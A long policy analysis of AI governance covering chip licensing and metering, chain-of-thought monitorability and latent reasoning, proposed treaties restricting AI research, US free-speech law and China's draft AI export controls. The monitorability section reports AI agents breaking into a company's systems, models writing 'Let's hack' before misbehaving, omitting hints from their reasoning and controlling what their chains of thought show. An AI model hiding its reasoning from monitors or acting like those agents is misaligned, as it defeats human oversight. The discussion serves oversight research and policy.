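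In the fastest case in the CNAS estimate, a meter would take five and a half years to come into wide use, about one and a half times as long as OpenAI's Jalapeño project needs to reach volume production. That is a very long time in the development of models. An engineer who specified a meter in January 2024, when CNAS published its report, would have done so eight months before the first reasoning model came out, and the meter would not be in wide use until mid-2029. By then, better algorithms would have made any fixed limit on operations much too high. The limit therefore has to be in a licence or in firmware, where officials can change it, although what the circuits can measure will stay fixed.

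### Which mechanisms depend on the model

A plain licence works equally well whatever the chip is running. If it allows a chip to run for a week, the owner can use that week for a transformer, a state-space model or a weather forecast, and officials cannot tell from the licence which one it is.

Limits on particular kinds of work are more informative but go out of date sooner. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that a licence must state its limit in a unit that hardware can measure, such as operations, tokens or running time. A token limit would miss much of the work of a model that reasons in its internal numerical states instead of by writing tokens. Counting operations is safer, but a meter on the circuits for matrix arithmetic would undercount a design that did more of its work in other circuits. O'Gara and colleagues list memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy and clock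 cycles as alternatives, and suggest metering several at once in case the important quantity changes. That would have helped with the H20, which was valuable for its memory bandwidth, a quantity the export rule did not cover.

A meter can handle a mixture-of-experts model because it counts the operations the chip actually performs. But officials run into difficulty when they treat the total as a sign of capability, as the EU's experience with DeepSeek-V3 suggests.

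Recognising a training run requires stronger assumptions. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody knows how well the classifiers would work on other architectures. They also rely on training looking different from ordinary use, but in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training time writing answers, just as it does for customers. Spreading training over distant data centres with little traffic between them could also make it harder to detect. O'Gara and colleagues expect such distributed training to weaken checks on workloads and clusters much more than it weakens licences or location checks.

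How well Ma and Forzani's throttle works also depends on the model. Slowing the cache has little effect on attention while a model writes an answer. They consider this unimportant because attention took up a small share of the total time in their tests, but those tests used texts of at most 4,096 tokens. With a text of several hundred thousand tokens, attention would take up much more of the time and the throttle would probably have less effect. In a hybrid like Kimi K3, where most layers are recurrent, the throttle might work better again. Somebody would have to retest the settings whenever developers adopted a new kind of model.

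FlexHEG could even let states regulate a model's architecture. If researchers found that certain architectures were much safer, Petrie and colleagues suggest, states could use guarantee processors to show one another that they were using those architectures. The processors could also block the training of risky architectures above a low limit on computing power. This is the most direct proposal so far for using chips to enforce a ban on a model design. Regulators would have to define the banned design in terms of what a guarantee processor can observe. To enforce a ban on recurrent layers, for example, the processor would have to recognise linear attention in both of the forms that developers can use to calculate it.

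### Old chips, faults and the power to withhold a licence

Any scheme that needs new circuits leaves out the chips already sold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accepts that these chips will remain uncovered during a long transition, but replies that the purpose is to make evasion more expensive, not impossible. Petrie and Aarne would also seal and film existing servers or replace their network cards. These answers are reasonable if the worry is who leads in AI, because old chips fall behind newer ones, but they are weaker if the worry is a particular dangerous ability, because old chips can still train capable models. A hundred thousand H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, several times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed.

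Faults could also stop legitimate work. If each security block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a failed one, or 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie replies that chipmakers can test the blocks as thoroughly as other circuits, and that large clusters already cope with broken chips. Failures that affect every chip at once would be worse. If the issuer lost its signing keys, all the chips would eventually stop for good, so Petrie recommends backups in several places and licences that last for days. A power cut would reset every allowance to zero, and restarting the 100,000-chip cluster would take a billion licences, one for each block. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing on this scale as an open research question. A throttle that slowed unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would make all of these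 failures less disruptive.

Buyers abroad are likely to worry more about deliberate shutdowns. A government that issues licences could withhold them in a trade dispute, and countries that make no advanced chips could do little about it. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global scheme "would have significant potential for abuse", and O'Gara and colleagues cite Clipper as a warning. China objected to the H20 when American lawmakers had only proposed tracking, so an off-switch would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

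One reply is to require several governments to approve each licence. The difficulty is that a dead man's switch stops the chip when nobody acts. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can shut down every chip by doing nothing. If three signatures are enough, it takes three governments to block a licence, so two governments cannot prevent a use they consider dangerous. A majority rule seems the better compromise, though it would not reassure a country that expected to be in the minority.

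Another reply is to build chips that can prove how their owners used them but have no off-switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that such chips would give states no new coercive power. However, they think early versions probably could not restrict what later updates contain, so an update might add an off-switch. Letting owners refuse updates would prevent this, but it would also leave security flaws unrepaired and rules out of date.

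The remaining difficulty is chipmakers outside the scheme. A requirement on Nvidia alone would favour Google, Amazon and others that design their own accelerators, though supporters can answer that every manufacturer could adopt a common open-source design. A requirement on American companies alone would favour Huawei, but this is less pressing for now because Huawei's output is low. Petrie and colleagues admit that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without the mechanism, but they argue that new factories are hard to hide and that leaving may not be worthwhile.

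They support this with a simple model in which states stay in the agreement if a defector has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. If losing is worth nothing and staying in is worth 1, these figures make defection worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost break-even. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would value defection at 1.10 and might prefer to build its own chips.

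## Keeping AI reasoning readable as a limit on model architecture

If guarantee processors worked, states could use them to stop one another from training architectures they considered dangerous. The clearest candidate is a design that lets a model reason at length without writing anything down. Today's reasoning models write out their intermediate reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other AI models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. In latent reasoning, a model does this reasoning in its internal numbers instead, which nobody can yet read reliably.

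### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer passes each token up a fixed stack of layers. Attention lets each layer use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but nothing from the top of the stack can return to the bottom except through the token the model writes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer performs one step of reasoning. A model with 100 layers can then take 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token, so it must write at least nine tokens along the way to solve a problem that needs 1,000 sequential steps.

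*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a model's written reasoning as working memory. It argues that a transformer has to use this memory for hard enough tasks, and that people can usually understand it because the model learned language from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is weaker protection because training can change that tendency.

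Models' written reasoning has already proved useful. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before misbehaving. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he and other investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

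### Coconut and recurrent depth

A language model's final layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally the model converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and uses it as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that skips the conversion and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. The model repeats this several times and returns to words only for the answer, so an overseer has no text to read between the question and the answer.

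A hidden state can carry much more information than a single token. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so one token conveys at most 17 bits. Its hidden state contains 7,168 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold almost 115,000 bits. A model can use only part of that capacity, but Hao and colleagues found that one hidden state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought usually follows only one.

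The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a logic test that required a search through linked facts, GPT-2 got 97% of answers right with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. On school mathematics, written reasoning did better, at 43% to 34%. Research on this kind of design has stayed with small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used models of at most four billion parameters.

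A model with recurrent depth, also called looping, still writes in words but needs fewer of them. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with eight layers. Two prepare the input, four form a block that the model can run many times, and two turn the result into the next token. With 50 loops, each token passes through 204 layers (2 + 4 × 50 + 2).

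Geiping and colleagues called their model, which had 3.5 billion parameters, a proof of concept. Its scores on reasoning tests improved as it looped more. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), at 50 loops it used about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* also reports that every loop delays the answer and that memory use grows because standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each loop.

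### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but said its depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If so, Astra would use at most about twice as many sequential steps per token as a 2023 model, which would make it very different from Coconut.

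Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card included tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
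| Obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability, in the UK institute's tests | 48% | 93% |

The increase in the first row is more relevant to architecture because it measures how much a model can do before it needs to write. The institute warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The other rows matter because a model that can control its written reasoning might also be able to leave things out. In March, OpenAI had published a paper called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but that reassurance no longer held about six months later.

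OpenAI does not blame the architecture for the decline. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who had since joined the company, attributed it to a jump in intelligence. Sebastian Raschka similarly argued, in an essay translated in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress would have raised the 3.6 minutes to between five and nine, and suggests that something else contributed to the rest.

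Outsiders cannot settle this without comparing versions of Astra with and without loops, but later evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as their perplexity falls, meaning as they predict text better. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. A rule that froze model architecture as it was in 2023 would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it.

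### Whether the text reflects the computation

Some researchers doubt that written reasoning deserves legal protection, because it may not describe what the model computes. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

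Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete but argue that it can still be useful. Using a hint is also easy, so a model does not need to write about it. Their argument is stronger for tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra a programming task along with a secret mathematics problem chosen to require such reasoning. A monitor that read both Astra's reasoning and its actions detected the secret problem every time.

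This does not show that a model must write down its intentions. Korbak and colleagues concede that the necessary notes could look innocent while the incriminating reasoning stays internal, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The set of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning is also growing. Readable reasoning is best treated as evidence that can reveal a problem, because finding nothing suspicious in it does little to show that a model is safe.

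OpenAI's staff disagree about how much safety should depend on readable reasoning. Joshua Achiam called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and opposed making readability a principle for the whole industry. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nobody has a replacement. Shavit has the better argument for the next year or two. Achiam's point counts more against a permanent statute, which could keep protecting chains of thought after they stop being informative.

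### Requests and promises

The 2025 paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK institute, among them Pachocki. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed it. They all spoke for themselves, not their employers. The paper asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability (how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing), publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

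The authors said that a developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacked readable reasoning, and should then document the decision. They did not ask for a ban on latent reasoning, and they allowed that a developer could reasonably give up a little readability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

Companies have done more to measure how well AI reasoning can be monitored than to promise to keep it readable. OpenAI built a set of tests in late 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could run them. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers report such results "as appropriate". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed four indicators: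 how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

OpenAI has made the firmest commitment. Its system card, as *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it, says the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not specify the limit, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had crossed it.

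OpenAI also tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself during training, because a model might then learn to produce reasoning that looks good. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that this is getting harder because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on some of its models' reasoning.

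No law, bill, formal standard or binding agreement between laboratories appears to require readable reasoning. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions transparency into chains of thought only as an example of an emerging safety measure. After the Astra report, several OpenAI employees called for a joint commitment by the leading laboratories, and Pachocki asked for "widely mandated safety bars", but not specifically for a rule on architecture.

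### Defining the target

A legal ban on "recurrent" models would cover far more than the worrying designs. Kimi K3 and other hybrids have recurrent layers, but these do not send finished results back to the start of the stack. Linch (2026) points out in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that even ordinary written reasoning is a kind of recurrence, because the model reads its own output and continues.

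The term "looped" is narrower but no more reliable. A developer could replace a four-layer block that runs ten times with ten identical copies of the block, 40 layers in all. The new model would do the same calculation without a loop.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) avoids this problem by adopting a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest run of sequential steps a model can take without passing through readable text. If each layer counts as one step, an ordinary 100-layer model has a depth of about 100. If it runs half of those layers three times, the depth is 50 + 3 × 50, or 200. If it instead uses 49 hidden states in place of words before it writes its next token, as in Coconut, the depth is about 5,000.

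The measure can be applied to architectures that nobody has invented yet, which makes it a much better legal target than a named design. It still needs a reference point, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is hard for outsiders to use because OpenAI never published that model's architecture. Redwood suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

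Several copies of a model might exchange internal states instead of messages in words, and Redwood notes that some ways of doing this would hardly increase the measured depth. It therefore wants companies to describe separately how their agents communicate. Depth also doesn't measure the quality of the text a model does write.

The alternative is to measure the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (how easily a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer). This is cheap to run, but an explanation could score well on both and still be wrong about why the model acted as it did.

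*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) instead tests whether a monitor reaches the right conclusion. The score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. This comes closest to what a regulator cares about, although the score depends on the monitor and the settings as well as the model. OpenAI found that Astra's scores mostly recovered when it wrote more, so a rule would have to specify how much effort the model should make during the test.

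### Checking from outside

The public learned about Astra's architecture from a leak. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post. The company also does not show customers the raw chain of thought, which Pachocki says is mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on publishing the reasoning because of the same concern. Customers may see a summary, but the UK institute found that up to 80% of summaries were missing during long simulated cyber tasks.

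An official inspector could do better without seeing the whole design. Redwood proposes that independent evaluators interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, then publish the approximate depth of the company's leading models. The evaluators would also run their own tests and repeat the evaluation about every six months. Redwood wants them to cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, so that outsiders learn about a new architecture while the company can still easily drop it.

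These checks would take more time than evaluators have been getting. The UK institute tested Astra for a limited period and could not finish testing the model as an agent, which is the testing most like real use. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

### What developers would give up

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a limit on latent reasoning would reduce frontier models' performance or increase the computation they need. Geiping's model suggests that looping saves memory, because a small model can do the work of a larger one, but saves much less computation. A developer forbidden to loop could get some of the same benefit by adding ordinary layers, but would need more memory. A depth limit would count those layers too, so the developer would have to make the model wider or let it write more.

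Writing out more reasoning takes time, and customers pay for the tokens. If latent reasoning turned out to be several times cheaper for the same quality, a company whose models reasoned only in words would struggle to compete. Companies probably lose little by holding back today, since OpenAI has stayed within twice GPT-4's depth and still built one of the strongest models available. That could change quickly if somebody learned to train much deeper loops, and the advantage of those loops might appear only in large models, as the transformer's partly did.

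### A ban or a duty to show monitorability

A government could ban models above a certain opaque depth, or it could allow any architecture if developers showed that monitors still worked to a given standard.

Like a compute threshold, the prohibition could apply before training, whereas a monitorability test needs a finished model. By then the company has a strong incentive to argue that a poor score is good enough. A fixed limit also makes gradual erosion harder. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not too worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4, but thought the risk of a slide towards many more loops "seems super bad". That slide is unusually easy because a developer can sometimes run the same trained model with more loops. A depth limit would therefore have to cover the highest number of loops in use, including any increase after release.

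But a prohibition would not address the other ways that reasoning can become less readable. Better text prediction is one, and OpenAI's evidence suggests it is important. The common limits on pre-training loss that Pachocki proposed in November would address it more directly than any rule on architecture. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes how some rewards in reinforcement learning also make reasoning less monitorable, without any change to the model's structure. A prohibition would also forbid a deep model even if researchers had learned to read its internal states.

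A duty to show monitorability would cover all these causes and let developers choose the remedy. One remedy may be to train models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a suitable training objective made models' reasoning more faithful and more useful to monitors, though it is unclear how well these gains survive further training.

Developers might optimise for a required score by training the reasoning to read well. The Frontier Model Forum warns against training chains of thought to "look nice" because they may then diverge from what the model does. Tests of whether monitors predict behaviour are harder to satisfy this way than tests of style, especially if independent evaluators keep some of them secret. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to be more monitorable and the model's score did not improve, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a model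 could not easily inflate its result.

The duty looks like the better main rule, with depth as a trigger for closer inspection. Redwood's proposal is similar, since a large increase in depth could prompt a new review regardless of the company's usual schedule. But it is voluntary and sets no passing score. Korbak and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody knew what level of monitorability was enough for safety in a given use, but a regulator would still have to choose a number.

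Enforcement would be easiest against a few large companies that want to sell in the regulator's market. It would be much harder against open models, because anyone who has the weights and the code can change how a model runs. Two of these models, ByteDance's Ouro and the small Nanbeige4.2-3B, already use loops. Both are far from the frontier, so a rule limited to the most capable systems could exclude them for now. A national rule would still not stop foreign laboratories from using deeper latent reasoning, and domestic companies would cite that as a reason to relax the rule.

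## Proposals to restrict research on AI algorithms

A rule on latent reasoning would limit which models companies may build, but not research into better ways to build them. A few proposals would restrict that research too. The most detailed is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would have governments halt progress towards such systems until they are safe, possibly for decades.

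*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed banning all training above an agreed amount of computing power. The MIRI draft adds limits on who may hold chips and on what researchers may study.

### The MIRI draft

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the limits that apply in practice are numerical.

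| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, get approval, use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban's main limit on training is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it more than threefold. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

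Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Governments would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, informers and intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, though on-chip mechanisms might later replace some of their work.

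Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at half their peak speed. At that rate, they could pass the reporting threshold in 15 days but would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast enough links or work on the same job, which makes it harder to disguise a large cluster as several small ones.

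The draft treaty would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A technique for training one large model across many small clusters, for example, would clearly make verification harder. The draft defines frontier methods broadly, including architectures, training algorithms, data selection and ways of dividing work among chips. It leaves out prompting, because prompting does not change a model's parameters.

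A Coalition Technical Body would propose the boundary between restricted and permitted research. Its director-general could change the boundary immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

The technical body would also keep a list of permitted techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP. A developer would hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only listed techniques. Either country's inspectors could refuse approval. If the list had contained only the standard methods of 2023, Moonshot would have needed both countries' consent before training a large model with the recurrent layers of Kimi Linear.

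Under this approach, every new architecture would be prohibited until officials listed it as permitted. Officials would therefore not have to describe dangerous architectures in advance, as design prohibitions usually require. They could still make exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Why the draft covers research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They argue for restricting research on AI algorithms because AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one still allows progress through the other.

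Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years 16 H100 chips could do what 432 could at the start. To keep the same control over capabilities, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to less than one. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

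They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency, because steady progress at least gives warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 for the training runs of 2023, which would make the problem far worse. A new approach unrelated to today's neural networks might need so few chips that the treaty's monitoring would miss it.

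### Aguirre's caps and liability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but he would mostly regulate the systems that companies build and run. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the total computation behind any model output at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at their 16-bit peak. Unlike the EU's threshold, the speed cap covers the computation a model uses after deployment.

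These caps are a backstop. Among systems below them, Aguirre is most concerned about those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies that create or operate such a system would face strict liability, meaning that an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges.

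A company could escape strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe for some other reason. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable, and a highly capable model that only answers questions has little autonomy. Aguirre hopes the liability would lead companies to choose these safer combinations before regulators wrote detailed rules.

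This approach fits the way AI causes harm better than a list of architectures would, and it would still apply if another architecture replaced the transformer. But a model's autonomy is not fixed. A customer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent with a fairly short program that carries out the model's suggestions and feeds back the results. Courts would then have to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer. Liability also deters a company only up to what it and its executives can lose, so it is little use against a catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong main instrument for large risks, and would add court orders to halt dangerous work and licences with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

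Aguirre also acknowledges that better algorithms might require lower caps or make computing power largely irrelevant. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent the development of such algorithms. Aguirre would accept that the caps become less effective in exchange for a less intrusive system, and would use the time gained to build better institutions.

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

In the United States, a government that tried to keep AI research secret would soon face a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would let federal agencies classify AI findings, including those made outside government. They raise doubts about the scheme, even though Scher also worked on the MIRI draft.

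One legal analysis concludes that courts would treat a restriction on AI algorithm research as a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. If the government prosecutes someone after publication, the public has at least heard the speech and can judge whether it deserved punishment. Under a prior restraint, the only people who know what the information was may be those who want to suppress it.

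The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to overcome the presumption. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely" cause such damage. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court had cited the sailing dates of troop ships as an example of information a government might suppress.

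Publishing a more efficient training algorithm is much less directly linked to harm than publishing a troopship's sailing date in wartime. Someone would have to use the algorithm and a great many chips to train a model, and the model would have to be capable and hostile enough to do great harm. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. That may be a sound reason for a treaty, but a legal test that requires near-certainty gives little weight to a small probability of an enormous loss.

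The government has met the test at least once. In March 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, to stop an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews. The government argued that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it.

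Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building the bomb took great industrial resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The case is the best American precedent for suppressing design knowledge that is useless without heavy equipment, but it is a weak one. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeal court could rule. The magazine printed the article that November. The injunction had delayed publication by only about half a year, even though nobody disputed the weapon's destructive power.

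Mark and Scher note that a public trial over a leak can reveal more secrets, so agencies often settle for administrative penalties. Prosecutions over nuclear data are especially rare.

### Encryption code and AI algorithms

The encryption disputes of the 1990s produced precedents closer to AI. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. In 1996 a district court held that the program's source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

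That ruling has less authority than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided. The panel's reasoning also covered only source code, not object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Other appeals courts have since protected source code while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. In 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

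Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write and discuss them as text, but probably not the weights, which nobody reads and which serve as instructions to a machine. The US government could so find it easier to block the release of a trained model than to block a paper explaining how to train one. University research would have the strongest protection, while a company's internal research might have less.

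A whitelist like MIRI's would probably be more likely than a publication ban to survive a challenge in an American court. It would bar companies from using unlisted techniques in large training runs, which is more like regulating a factory than censoring a journal. The accompanying restrictions on research would still be vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Approval before training or release

Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept approval regulation, under which developers need permission to train or release a model. Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear plants already work under such systems. Even if a model counts as speech, American law allows some licensing of speech if there are procedural safeguards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, with the burden of proof on the censor.

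The main obstacles are in administrative law. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes rules of vast economic or political importance, so no agency could simply stretch an old statute to cover AI training. Once Congress had acted, the agency would usually have to publish a draft rule, take comments and answer them before the rule took effect. Mark and Scher warn that this process may be too slow for AI. Congress could write the safety standards into law, but they would then be even harder to change.

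Approval regulation also addresses only part of what the MIRI draft covers, because examining a finished model or the plan for a training run does nothing about an idea that someone has already posted online.

### China's draft export list

China already controls technical knowledge through its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026).

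According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a model falls into the licensed category if it uses at least 10²⁶ training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Agents have a separate list of criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough.

| Ability | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Planning | Chains of 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
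| Cooperation | 60 agents at once, taking at most twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
| Tool use | 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success when combining three or more |

China's draft export controls cover some other AI agents only if they meet several conditions together. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft also covers design techniques for AI chips with stacked or closely packed dies. A stricter category, which bans exports outright, includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, models trained on what the state classes as core data, and high-performance agents for defence or critical infrastructure.

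These definitions are much more specific than "research that advances towards superintelligence", but several are awkward. The parameter count includes all of a model's parameters, so Kimi K3 qualifies with 2.8 trillion although it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. The top-ten criterion keeps up with progress without any action by officials, but a competitor's release could change whether a company is free to export a model. The figures for agents depend on the test. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 subtasks 90% of the time would meet the standard, but if its errors are independent, it would complete the whole chain only 12% of the time.

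The draft exempts any technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and these exemptions matter more than the numerical limits. 荣 gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an example. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, and ranks in the top ten, but DeepSeek has published its weights under a permissive licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify for this exemption because it is closed.

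In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) of the state news agency Xinhua report the commerce ministry's explanation of revisions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Companies could still sell access to a restricted model through an app or over the internet, but would need a licence to install it on a customer's servers abroad. They would automatically get licences for new open-source releases, joint research abroad and the manufacture of Chinese chip designs in foreign foundries, almost as soon as they filed the paperwork. The ministry gave preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control as reasons for the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the controls in the context of China's competition with Washington.

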